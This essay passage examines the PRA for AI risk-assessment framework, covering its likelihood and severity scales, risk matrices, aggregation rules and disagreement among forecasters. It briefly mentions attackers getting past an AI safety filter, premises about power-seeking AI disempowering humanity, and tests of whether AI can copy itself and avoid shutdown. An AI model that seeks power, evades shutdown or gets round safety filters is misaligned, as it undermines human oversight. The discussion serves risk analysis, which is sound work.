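That works only if the examples have the right odds, and several don't. The first three columns of the table below come from Wisakanto and colleagues. The last two are a check that isn't in their paper. The poker odds assume a five-card hand.

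| Level | Range of probability | One of its reference examples | Correct odds | Correct level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 in 10 or more | Rolling a six | 1 in 6 | 8 |
| 7 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Seven heads in a row | 1 in 128 | 6 |
| 6 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | A double six three times in a row | 1 in 46,656 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | A straight flush in poker | 1 in 72,193 | 4 |
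| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Four of a kind in poker | 1 in 4,165 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | A royal flush in poker | 1 in 649,740 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | Twenty heads in a row | 1 in 1,048,576 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | Winning a major lottery with one ticket | 1 in 292 million (US Powerball) | None |
| 0 | 1 in 1 trillion or less | A perpetual motion machine | Zero | 0 |

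The straight flush and four of a kind seem to have been swapped, since each would be correct at the other's level. The double sixes are off by two levels. An assessor who judged a scenario about as likely as the double sixes, and so assigned it level 6, would overstate its probability more than fortyfold. Some of the sporting examples are also doubtful. The second example at level 6 is a mediocre bowler's perfect game, which takes twelve strikes in a row. To have even a 1 in 1,000 chance of that, the bowler would have to make strikes 56% of the time, which is too often for a mediocre bowler.

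Wisakanto and colleagues describe the likelihood levels as successive factors of ten, but there is a gap of four factors of ten between level 1, which stops at 1 in 100 million, and level 0, which begins at 1 in a trillion. An assessor who estimates a chance of 1 in a billion therefore has no level to assign. The choice between the two levels matters most for the worst harms. In the risk matrix, which combines severity and likelihood, a globally catastrophic scenario gets a risk level of 6 out of 9 at likelihood level 1 and zero at likelihood level 0.

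The errors are easy to fix, but there is no sign of a corrected edition on the project's website. The latest workbook in PRA for AI's release list dates from November 2024. The next one, due in June 2025, is listed with a more detailed taxonomy but no change to the scales. Until a correction appears, assessors should use the numerical ranges and ignore the examples.

The ranges are enough to grade the hospital scenarios using their made-up probabilities. The scenario with 2,000 deaths has a 0.05% chance, which is level 5, and the one with 60 deaths has a 0.5% chance, which is level 6. The mildest has a chance of exactly 10%, which is on the boundary between levels 7 and 8, and the paper gives no rule for choosing between them.

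Assessors also have to check what the probability refers to. Most of the reference examples are chances per attempt, such as one hand of cards, but a likelihood grade covers the whole assessment period. If each scan has a 1 in a million chance of leading to a death and the hospitals take 10 million scans in five years, the assessors should expect about ten deaths. At least one death is almost certain, even though the chance per scan sounds like level 2 or 3.

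### Why the bands need numbers

A simpler scale would use words such as "unlikely" instead of odds, but people interpret such words very differently. The best-known evidence comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, which gives its probability terms fixed meanings. "Very likely", for example, means a chance of at least 90%.

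Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) tested how the public interprets the IPCC's likelihood terms in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, using 25 samples of people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers generally took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their interpretations were closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared next to the term.

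Misreadings of this kind would do more damage in an assessment of catastrophic risk. The IPCC's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything up to 1%, a range that would include seven of the nine likelihood levels in PRA for AI. A reader who takes 1 in 10,000 to mean 2% is off by only about two percentage points but overestimates the risk by a factor of 200.

The names of the severity levels have the same weakness. The words alone don't make clear that an "extreme" harm is worse than a "devastating" one, or that the difference can be tens of millions of deaths. Adding numbers to the names lets two assessors find out whether they disagree about the scenario or only about the vocabulary, though it doesn't make their estimates correct.

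### Putting unlike harms on one scale

The severity scale equates very different losses. Wisakanto and colleagues set the bounds on deaths first, then translated them into equivalent amounts of other harms. Apparent misprints aside, one death counts the same as $10 million of damage or 300 people out of work for a year. The scale also rates Brexit and the Iraq War as equally severe.

These rates let a regulator compare a medical product with a hacking tool. But they are moral judgements, and someone could reasonably think that 300 lost jobs are much less bad than a death. Wisakanto and colleagues don't defend their rates or give a rule for adding up different kinds of harm. Suppose a scenario involves 500 deaths and $5 billion of damage. Each is level 2 on its own, but at the scale's own conversion rate they are together equivalent to 1,000 deaths, which is level 3.

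Lost trust is even harder to rate because the severity table has no category for it. The rows for social disruption and geopolitical effects describe mass protests, riots, martial law and wars. A country whose institutions quietly get worse at their work might have none of these for years. For intangible harms such as lost trust, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest structured expert judgement, including Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from a few guessed quantities.

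In the hospital case, such an estimate might start with a million older women who hear about the missed clots and lose trust in their doctors. One in ten of them puts off seeing a doctor about something serious, and one in 200 of those dies as a result. That makes 500 deaths, or level 2. If the last guess were one in 100, there would be 1,000 deaths, or level 3, and nobody knows which guess is better. The calculation also includes lost trust only when it leads to deaths. It leaves out the harm to a woman who never falls ill but spends ten years believing that her doctors don't take her seriously.

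Some other schemes avoid the conversion. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates each reported incident in 13 categories of harm, including separate ones for psychological and epistemic harm. Each category has five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. An assessor can then see that an incident was bad in one way and harmless in another. But the tracker rates incidents one at a time, so it doesn't capture diffuse harms that build up over many events, such as the harm from the hospital flaw.

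The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix*, a guidance table from the Australian government, also gives separate examples for each type of risk. For access to public services, a brief technical fault that keeps nobody out is "insignificant", while a limited and reversible loss of access is "minor". Such examples are a natural way to describe harms that nobody can count, but they don't help an assessor decide whether a severe loss of access is worse than a moderate number of injuries.

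The American think tank SCSP (the Special Competitive Studies Project) leaves that decision to the user, who sets the weight of each category according to the sector and context. This makes it clearer who is making the moral judgement. But two assessors who choose different weights cannot compare their totals, and comparison was the reason for having a single scale. A sensible compromise would be to grade each kind of harm separately and publish those grades before converting them to a single scale.

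### Weighing the harm against the remedy

Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, use scenarios for a different purpose, which is to improve the European Union's AI Act, still a draft when they wrote. The draft put AI systems into four categories, from minimal to unacceptable risk, mostly according to the technology and the area of use. AI safety components in medical devices, for example, counted as high-risk. The scan reader would be high-risk whether it ran in one hospital or 300, and whether or not a radiologist checked its readings. Novelli and colleagues call this a static view of risk and argue that it could make the rules too strict for some systems and too lenient for others.

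Their alternative adapts a framework that the IPCC developed for climate risk. Assessors describe a concrete scenario and grade its risk by looking at how four things interact:

| Determinant | In the hospital case |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The system misses clots in older women |
| Exposure | The number of older women whose scans it reads |
| Vulnerability | How likely these women are to die if nobody treats the clot |
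| Response | Second readings, audits and comparisons of death rates |

They also consider what drives each of the four, and how the risk combines with risks from outside AI. For instance, a shortage of radiologists would increase the number of scans the system reads and weaken the response. PRA for AI would cover most of this as steps in a pathway. The advantage of four fixed headings is that every assessor has to ask how many people the flaw reaches and who is checking before grading it.

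Novelli and colleagues next apply a proportionality test from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy, a step with no counterpart in PRA for AI's severity scale. The test weighs the values that an AI system helps or harms against how much the legal restrictions would interfere with those values. If the restrictions would interfere with the values far more than they protect them, the system is in the wrong risk category for that scenario.

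Suppose a regulator considers banning the scan reader. A ban would protect older women from its blind spot but delay diagnoses for everyone else, and some of those patients might die. Requiring an independent second reading for older women would protect them with much less harm to other patients, so it would probably be the better option under the test. A severity grade isn't enough to make this decision because it leaves out benefits. A system that kills 2,000 people is at level 3 even if its faster diagnoses save 5,000 others.

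Keeping the two questions separate is reasonable, since a regulator needs to know how large a risk is before deciding whether it's worth taking. The proportionality test also doesn't solve the problem of comparing unlike harms. Somebody still has to decide how to weigh a delayed diagnosis against a missed clot, or privacy against safety, and two lawyers may well disagree about that as much as two assessors do about the price of a death.

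## Combining steps and scenarios into a risk level

Few assessors could directly estimate how likely the hospital system is to kill 2,000 people. A disaster that size takes several steps, so they estimate the chance of each step and combine the results. They then use a matrix to turn the scenario's likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9, and they report the highest level they find. Each of these simple operations can obscure information that readers of the final report would want.

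### Multiplying along a pathway

Wisakanto and colleagues illustrate the first operation with a person who misuses an AI system:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the last factor is the chance that harm occurs given that somebody has misused the capability. The hospital case involves no misuse, but the assessors can break up their worst scenario in the same way. The figures are made up and cover five years.

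| Step | Band | Best guess |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals stop second readings altogether | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Rival products copy the flaw, given the first step | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Nobody notices until 2,000 people have died, given the first two steps | 0.1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0.00001 to 0.01 | 0.0005 |

Multiplying the best guesses gives a probability of 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. But assessors can often defend only the bands. Multiplying the lower ends gives 1 in 100,000, and multiplying the upper ends gives 1 in 100. This range covers likelihood levels 4, 5 and 6. Since 2,000 deaths is severity level 3, the scenario's risk level could be 3, 4 or 5. Each additional step with a tenfold band would make the range ten times wider.

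The true probability is more likely to be near the middle of that range than at the ends. If each step's true value were uniformly distributed on a logarithmic scale within its band, and the three values were independent, the product would fall in level 5 two-thirds of the time. But someone who is too optimistic about one step is probably too optimistic about the others, so the ends are more likely than this calculation implies.

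One very unlikely step makes the whole scenario very unlikely, because the product of the steps' probabilities is never higher than the smallest of them. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore encourage assessors to look for a hard prerequisite, such as an ability that the pathway requires but tests show the system lacks. For instance, if rival companies could not obtain the original system's readings, the hospital assessors could grade this scenario as very unlikely without first working out whether second readings will stop.

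That only works if the harm can't happen without the step. Two thousand people might also die without any copying, if the flaw lasted long enough. The 0.05% is the chance of one route to the disaster, and adding details to the scenario lowers that figure without reducing the overall risk of the disaster.

### When one step changes the next

Each factor has to take the earlier steps into account, and this is easy to get wrong. Suppose rival companies train their products on scan readings bought from hospitals. As long as doctors reread the scans, they correct many of the system's mistakes before the hospitals sell the data. If doctors stop, the rivals buy those mistakes too. The chance of copying might be 2% if second readings have stopped and 0.1% if they continue. Since there is a 5% chance that they stop, the overall chance of copying is about 0.2%.

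Now suppose the assessors ask a radiologist how likely second readings are to stop and a software expert how likely rivals are to copy the flaw, but forget to tell the software expert to assume that second readings have stopped. The experts answer 5% and 0.2%, both correctly. Multiplying these by the 50% for the last step gives 0.005%, a tenth of the right figure, so the scenario falls to likelihood level 4 and risk level 3.

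Dependence between steps can also lower a probability. If the end of second readings alarmed the regulator enough to order an audit, the chance that nobody notices the deaths would be less than 50%.

Wisakanto and colleagues tell assessors to consider dependence between steps and how often each step has an opportunity to occur. In one of their examples, testers posing as attackers get past a system's safety filter 30% of the time. An attacker who tried ten times would have a 97% chance of getting through at least once if the attempts were independent. But if the filter always lets through three kinds of request in ten and always blocks the rest, an attacker with only one kind of request would have a 30% chance however often they tried. The assessor has to know why the filter failed as well as how often, which is a good reason to treat the 30% as partial evidence, as Wisakanto and colleagues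 do.

They say the most crucial improvement in handling uncertainty would be methods for modelling correlated failures across several AI systems. The hospital scenario depends on such a failure, in which rival products make the same mistake.

### From two grades to one

The table below is most of PRA for AI's risk matrix. It leaves out the rows for likelihood levels 3, 2 and 0.

| Likelihood level | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 | Severity 6 |
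|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The matrix rates all three hospital scenarios at risk level 4, from the 10% chance of five deaths to the 0.05% chance of 2,000, so its rating does not distinguish a frequent mishap from a rare disaster. Kaplan and Garrick made the same objection to multiplying probability by consequence.

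In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, the standard criticism of matrices, the risk analyst Tony Cox (2008) found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. It can give very different risks the same rating, or rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Yet people commonly believe that a matrix's ranking reflects an underlying numerical ranking, according to the blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009).

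PRA for AI's matrix has both problems if one measures risk by expected deaths, meaning the number of deaths times their probability. Risk level 6 includes a 1 in 100 million chance of 500 million deaths, which is 5 expected deaths. It also includes a chance of just under 1 in 1,000 of almost as many deaths, which is nearly 500,000 expected deaths. The next table shows two pairs of invented scenarios. In each pair, the scenario with more expected deaths gets the lower risk level.

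| Pair | Scenario | Severity level | Likelihood level | Risk level | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 2,000 chance of 100,000 deaths | 4 | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| A | 1 in 50 million chance of 600 million deaths | 6 | 1 | 6 | 12 |
| B | 1 in 2,000 chance of 2 million deaths | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1,000 |
| B | 1 in 50 chance of 1,000 deaths | 3 | 7 | 6 | 20 |

A cell-by-cell check of the full matrix shows that a higher-rated scenario is guaranteed to have more expected deaths only if it is at least four risk levels above the other. For example, a scenario rated 9 always has more expected deaths than one rated 5, but a scenario rated 7 doesn't always have more than one rated 4.

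Risk matrices have also misranked risks in other fields. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example of Cox's in which a matrix from an American military standard ranks two fuel leaks the wrong way round. A review of oil-industry papers in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, found that most used inconsistently coloured matrices, so that some red cells, which call for action, were less risky than some yellow ones.

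Cox's harshest finding is that matrices can be "worse than useless" when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, that is, when the more likely harms tend to be the smaller ones. To illustrate, a two-by-two matrix might count anything under 50% as unlikely and anything under 50 deaths as minor. It would rate a risk low if it is both unlikely and minor, and medium if it is only one of the two.

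| Risk | Rating | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 70% chance of 5 deaths | Medium | 3.5 |
| 40% chance of 35 deaths | Low | 14 |
| 5% chance of 70 deaths | Medium | 3.5 |

In each of these risks, the percentage and the number of deaths add up to 75. Among the risks on that line, the matrix gives a low rating to those with more expected deaths and a medium rating to those with fewer. When two of these risks have different ratings, using the ratings to decide which is worse always gives the wrong answer, while tossing a coin would be right half the time. PRA for AI's matrix has far more cells, so its errors should be less systematic. But its users still face risks whose likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, since AI systems make small mistakes all the time and have yet to cause a catastrophe.

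The levels are also a poor guide to safety spending. If the hospitals halved the chance of the worst scenario from 0.05% to 0.025%, the scenario would stay at likelihood level 5 and the report would look the same. A minor fix that lowered the chance of another scenario from 0.101% to 0.099% would take that scenario down a level. Someone with a limited budget and a target to meet would be tempted to choose the minor fix.

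### The case for using a matrix anyway

One could reply that expected deaths are the wrong measure. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that, for global catastrophes, decisions should depend more on the size of the possible harm and a reasoned case that it could happen than on a precise probability, and that a lack of data calls for more precaution. One could also argue that losing 600 million people at once is worse than losing the same number in separate accidents, because societies might never recover. The matrix would then be right about pair A, and its extra weight on catastrophe would be deliberate.

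But that can't justify pair B, where the lower-rated scenario has more expected deaths and is also the larger catastrophe. The same problem can arise elsewhere, because over much of the matrix one step up in severity offsets one step down in likelihood. A step in likelihood is a factor of 10, while a step in severity multiplies the minimum number of deaths by between 20 and about 140, so the matrix often gives large disasters less weight than a ranking by expected deaths would. To reach risk level 7, a scenario needs at least 70 expected deaths at severity level 3, but 3,500 at level 5 and 500 at level 6. Only some very unlikely catastrophes, like the one in pair A, get extra weight. If Wisakanto and colleagues want precaution about the worst outcomes, they should raise several of the numbers in the right-hand columns.

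Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, defends matrices as practical tools that keep a workshop on track, give some consistency to priorities and direct decision-makers to the worst risks. He adds that the discussion they provoke is sometimes more useful than the rating. He concedes that people who are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda can produce misleading ratings. In another article, he argues that Cox and other critics study poorly defined matrices without the inputs people use in practice. He compares this to finding a drug's lethal dose in a laboratory, which shows little about how people take it.

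This is a fair point about matrices with labels such as "moderate" and "possible". PRA for AI uses numerical bounds and requires assessors to record their reasons, which should remove some of the ambiguity that Cox criticized. But the matrix ranks the two pairs above badly even when assessors know every probability and death toll exactly.

The argument about discussion is stronger. Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells risk-management software, says people should spend less time deciding whether a probability is a 3 or a 4, and more time mapping accident scenarios and checking that the critical safeguards are reliable. Assessors using PRA for AI have already mapped the scenarios by the time they reach the matrix. They would lose little by using the risk level only to sort a long list and going back to the scenarios for close decisions.

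Risk matrices may also be repairable. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) proposes a framework for public hazard warnings that starts from probabilistic forecasts of the severity of a hazard or its impact. The framework is meant to prevent perverse warnings and let forecasters evaluate their performance consistently. AI assessors could likewise estimate a probability for each severity level instead of choosing one cell. They would find it much harder to evaluate their estimates, because forecasters observe the outcomes of many storms, while an AI assessor may never observe the catastrophe in question.

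Cox concludes that people should use risk matrices with caution and carefully explain the judgements built into them. He also notes that little research has rigorously tested whether matrices improve decisions, so neither he nor their defenders can say how much they help or harm in practice.

### The highest scenario sets the level

An assessment can produce dozens of scenarios, and few readers will read them all. PRA for AI reports the highest risk level found in each group of aspects, such as reasoning or operational affordances, and the highest level in the whole assessment.

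Wisakanto and colleagues chose the maximum so that averages and milder scenarios would not dilute the assessors' findings about the worst pathways. If a system had one scenario at level 7 and nine at level 1, the average would be 1.6, which seems harmless. A developer could even lower the average by adding trivial scenarios. An AI assessment tool from Lehigh University comes with the same advice, that "averages hide problems", and the example of a system that has a moderate overall score but is dangerous for privacy.

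However, the maximum ignores how many scenarios there are. Suppose the scan reader has ten separate blind spots, each with a 0.5% chance of killing 100 people. Each one is at likelihood level 6 and severity level 2, so each gets risk level 4, and the report gives the system a 4. If the ten are independent, the chance that at least one of them happens is:

1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁰ ≈ 0.049

If the ten scenarios are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 4.9%, which is likelihood level 7 and risk level 5. If one cause would trigger all ten together, the chance stays at 0.5%, but 1,000 people die. That is severity level 3, and the risk level is again 5.

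The reported level therefore depends on how assessors divide up the danger. A team that wrote a single scenario called "one of the blind spots goes unnoticed" would report a 5, while a more thorough team that wrote ten scenarios would report a 4 for the same system, making it look safer. A developer who wanted a lower number could split each danger into more detailed scenarios, and readers might well mistake the detail for diligence.

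Adding up the scenarios would create a different problem. PRA for AI's categories overlap, so assessors may record the same hospital flaw under three of them. A sum would count the flaw three times, whereas the maximum counts it once. To get a fair total, somebody would have to merge the duplicates and judge which of the remaining scenarios are independent.

The maximum can also be too high. If assessors have a 10% chance of grading any one scenario a level too high, and ten scenarios really belong at the same level, there is a 65% chance that at least one gets too high a grade and raises the overall result. With a long list of scenarios, the rule can therefore understate risk in one way and overstate it in another, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. Someone who fears a missed catastrophe more than a false alarm may accept overstating the risk, but understating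 it is hard to defend as precaution.

A better summary would be the chance that deaths reach each severity level, which is a banded version of Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve. For example, the assessors could report a 5% chance of at least 20 deaths and a 0.05% chance of at least 700. They would still have to merge duplicate scenarios and make assumptions about dependence, but they could state those assumptions next to the result.

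### What the reader receives

PRA for AI's workbook, a spreadsheet that guides assessors through the process, produces three documents.

The *report card* summarizes the assessment. It records who assessed which version of the system, when, with what access and under what assumptions. It also lists the highest risk level for each group of aspects, with separate columns for direct risks and for risks that assessors found by combining aspects or applying propagation operators. The columns show whether the danger comes from one feature of the system or from several acting together. The card also gives the highest level overall, although Wisakanto and colleagues warn that reducing the results to a single figure for the whole system loses critical information.

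The *tallied risk matrix* shows how many scenarios fall in each combination of severity and likelihood, which partly makes up for the highest-scenario rule. The ten blind spots appear on the report card only as a 4, but the tally has a 10 in the cell for severity 2 and likelihood 6. The tally still doesn't show whether these are ten separate dangers or one danger that the assessors wrote down ten times.

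To find that out, the reader needs the *output log*, which contains every completed scenario with the reasons for its grades and stays fixed once the assessment is finished. PRA for AI requires readers to consult the tally and the log alongside the report card, but the spreadsheet can't prevent a busy executive from reading only the card.

The report card has one more view of the results, called *focused aggregation*. Assessors link each scenario to one or more kinds of damage to society, and the workbook displays the results in a table and a radar chart. The six default dimensions are:

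- erosion of the social fabric, including trust within communities
- unravelling of the economic system
- failure of critical infrastructure
- breakdown of governance
- breakdown of the environment
- disintegration of public health

Whoever commissions the assessment can replace these with other categories, such as the risks that a particular regulation covers. A health ministry, for example, would have little use for a risk level for "reasoning" but would want to know about every scenario that threatens public health. If a dimension has no scenarios, the assessors may have overlooked it.

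The hospital scenarios would go under public health, and the patients' loss of trust in their doctors under the social fabric. Neither fits perfectly, because PRA for AI defines the public health dimension as a widespread collapse of healthcare systems and overall population health, and 2,000 deaths over five years falls far short of that. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the links rely heavily on the assessor's judgement and want more objective criteria for them.

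The radar chart can also mislead. A scenario at level 8 has at least eleven times the expected deaths of one at level 4, and could have billions of times as many, but its spoke is only twice as long.

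## How much depends on the assessor

Two teams could assess the hospital system and produce different report cards without either making a mistake. PRA for AI fixes the scales and the matrix, but assessors still decide what to grade and what to count as evidence. The table uses made-up figures to show how these decisions could change the result.

| Choice | One team | Another team | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
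| Which hazards to pursue | Missed clots | Theft of patients' scans | The second report never mentions the clots |
| Where the pathway ends | With 60 deaths from untreated clots | With women who lose trust and avoid doctors, which adds 1,000 deaths | Severity level 2 or 3 |
| Which evidence counts | A trial in which doctors reread every scan | Records from a hospital where nobody did | A low or a high chance that the flaw goes unnoticed |
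| Which band to choose | A 0.9% chance | A 1.1% chance | Likelihood level 6 or 7 |
| When to stop looking | After one blind spot | After ten | One scenario or ten |

Wisakanto and colleagues accept that the risk levels may not be perfectly reproducible. They expect the most subjectivity where assessors judge how a technical capability causes harm across society. They require assessors to write down every reason, and a reader can use this record to find where two teams disagreed, but not to determine which team was right.

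### How far informed people disagree

In 2021, Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, argued that power-seeking AI systems could permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He broke the argument into six premises, each conditional on the ones before, and multiplied their probabilities. Open Philanthropy then asked outside reviewers for their own figures. In its instructions, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, it asked for rough probabilities even for loosely defined claims, because it considered these more useful than words such as "plausible". The forecasting company Good Judgment later put nearly the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The table compares Carlsmith's figures with theirs and with those of one reviewer, the philosopher Christian Tarsney.

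| Premise, given the ones above it | Carlsmith | Tarsney | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced planning systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 55% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Some of the unsafe systems seek power in very damaging ways | 65% | 40% | 25% |
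| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 50% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 80% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 3.5% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did and the last three much lower ones. The large disagreements were therefore about what happens after someone has built a dangerous system, and testing the system could not settle them.

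The result also depends on when a team combines its members' estimates. The median of the superforecasters' overall estimates was 1%, but multiplying their median answers for the six steps gives only 0.2%. A team that combined its members' views on each step before multiplying could report a fifth of the risk it would have found by multiplying each member's answers and then combining the results.

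Other reviewers were much further apart. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put the total above 77%. The philosopher David Thorstad put it at 0.00002%, according to a reader's comment on Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The two estimates fall in likelihood levels 8 and 2 of PRA for AI. Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to more than 10% and wrote that the superforecasters' reviews had changed his view only somewhat.

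The reviewers might have agreed more if they had talked to one another. The Forecasting Research Institute tested the effect of discussion in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, many of them specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or biological threats, and paid them for persuading others as well as for accuracy. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%.

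Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion changed neither side's views much. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no outcome will soon prove them wrong. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term.

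Temperament may also affect the estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war. Selection may explain some of the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. Readers of the announcement pointed out that about 42% of the experts, but 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which worry about AI is common. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

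Some participants later blamed the format, which relied on written comments among mostly anonymous teammates. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller follow-up to find out what drives the disagreement about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes this "adversarial collaboration", in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics took part in eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. By the end, both groups could summarise each other's arguments well.

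| Median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |

Even that small change may have had little to do with the discussion. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of those six said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

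The risk matrix in PRA for AI would hide most of the two groups' remaining disagreement. The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, which belongs at severity level 6. At that level, the matrix assigns risk level 8 to a 0.12% chance and risk level 9 to a 20% chance, so the groups' report cards would differ by only one risk level even though their estimates differ by a factor of more than 160.

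The groups agreed on more than those figures suggest. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. They disagreed mainly about speed. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this by 2450. How much the two groups seem to disagree would therefore depend on the time frame of the assessment.

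The worried group was also more willing to trust arguments with several steps of theory, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help predict the future. This disagreement is awkward for scenario-based assessment, because a risk pathway with little evidence behind it is an argument of this kind.

The participants looked for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best they found was a report from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or from a similar group, on whether AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap of 22.7 percentage points by about 1.2 points.

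Checking forecasts against outcomes has not settled the matter either. Of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament, 38 now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and that accuracy had no significant correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

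In the more recent *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Bridget Williams and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about a narrower scenario, a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert gave it a 0.3% chance per year, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match a team of expert virologists on a test of laboratory problems. Most of the experts didn't expect a model to do this before 2030, but testing in 2025 found one that already had. Tying an estimate to an observable result at least lets later readers see which of the two figures applies.

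### How a scenario affects the person grading it

Assessors who agree may simply share a bias, and written scenarios are good at producing several.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) described the best-known of these, the *conjunction fallacy*, in which people judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of the events alone. In one experiment, they asked 115 people at a 1982 forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts, to estimate the chances of events in 1983. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. The second scenario can't be more likely than the first, because it includes the suspension and adds an invasion. But the geometric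 mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the first and 0.47% for the second.

The invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations, which made the story easier to believe. In the hospital case, "the system kills 2,000 people" sounds far-fetched. It sounds plausible once the scenario says that doctors stop rereading scans and rival products copy the flaw, although each added condition makes the scenario less likely.

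Grading each step separately and multiplying should protect against this, but it can make estimates too low. Good Judgment asked its superforecasters about this problem. *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reproduces the question, which lists two possible causes. People may fail to assume that all the earlier steps have happened, or they may avoid giving a step an extreme probability even when one is warranted. The second error compounds across steps, so grading six steps at 90% each instead of 98% lowers the result from 89% to 53%. An assessor could reasonably grade the whole scenario as well as its steps, and look again if the two answers are far apart.

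A second bias comes from naming the parts of a category. Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) asked Stanford students for the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a given cause. Students who considered "natural causes" as a single category gave it 58%. Others gave separate figures for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, which added up to 73%. Tversky and Koehler argued that naming the parts reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes the ones they knew about more salient. The car fault tree, with its missing branches, showed the reverse effect. A team that writes ten detailed scenarios about cyberattacks and one about medicine may therefore judge cyberattacks more likely than it otherwise would.

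Imagining an event can have a similar effect. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll (1978) had people imagine its outcome. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than those who imagined Gerald Ford winning. Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985) found that the effect can reverse when the event is hard to imagine. They had students try to imagine catching an invented disease. Students given familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, thought they were more likely to get it, while those given vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to.

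If assessors behave the same way, writing a scenario about a terrorist with a bioweapon will make that scenario seem more likely. Writing one about institutions that slowly get worse at their jobs might make it seem less likely, because it is hard to picture. Nobody seems to have tested this on AI assessors.

The format of the question can matter more than any of this. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that, in a survey of the public linked to the 2022 tournament, people asked for the odds of human extinction gave answers about six orders of magnitude lower than people asked for a percentage. One explanation suggested in the comments is that examples of very unlikely events had pulled the answers down. PRA for AI's likelihood scale uses both odds and such examples. An employee of the institute thought that experts would be less susceptible than the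 public, but even a thousandfold difference would change an estimate by three likelihood levels.

### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's method

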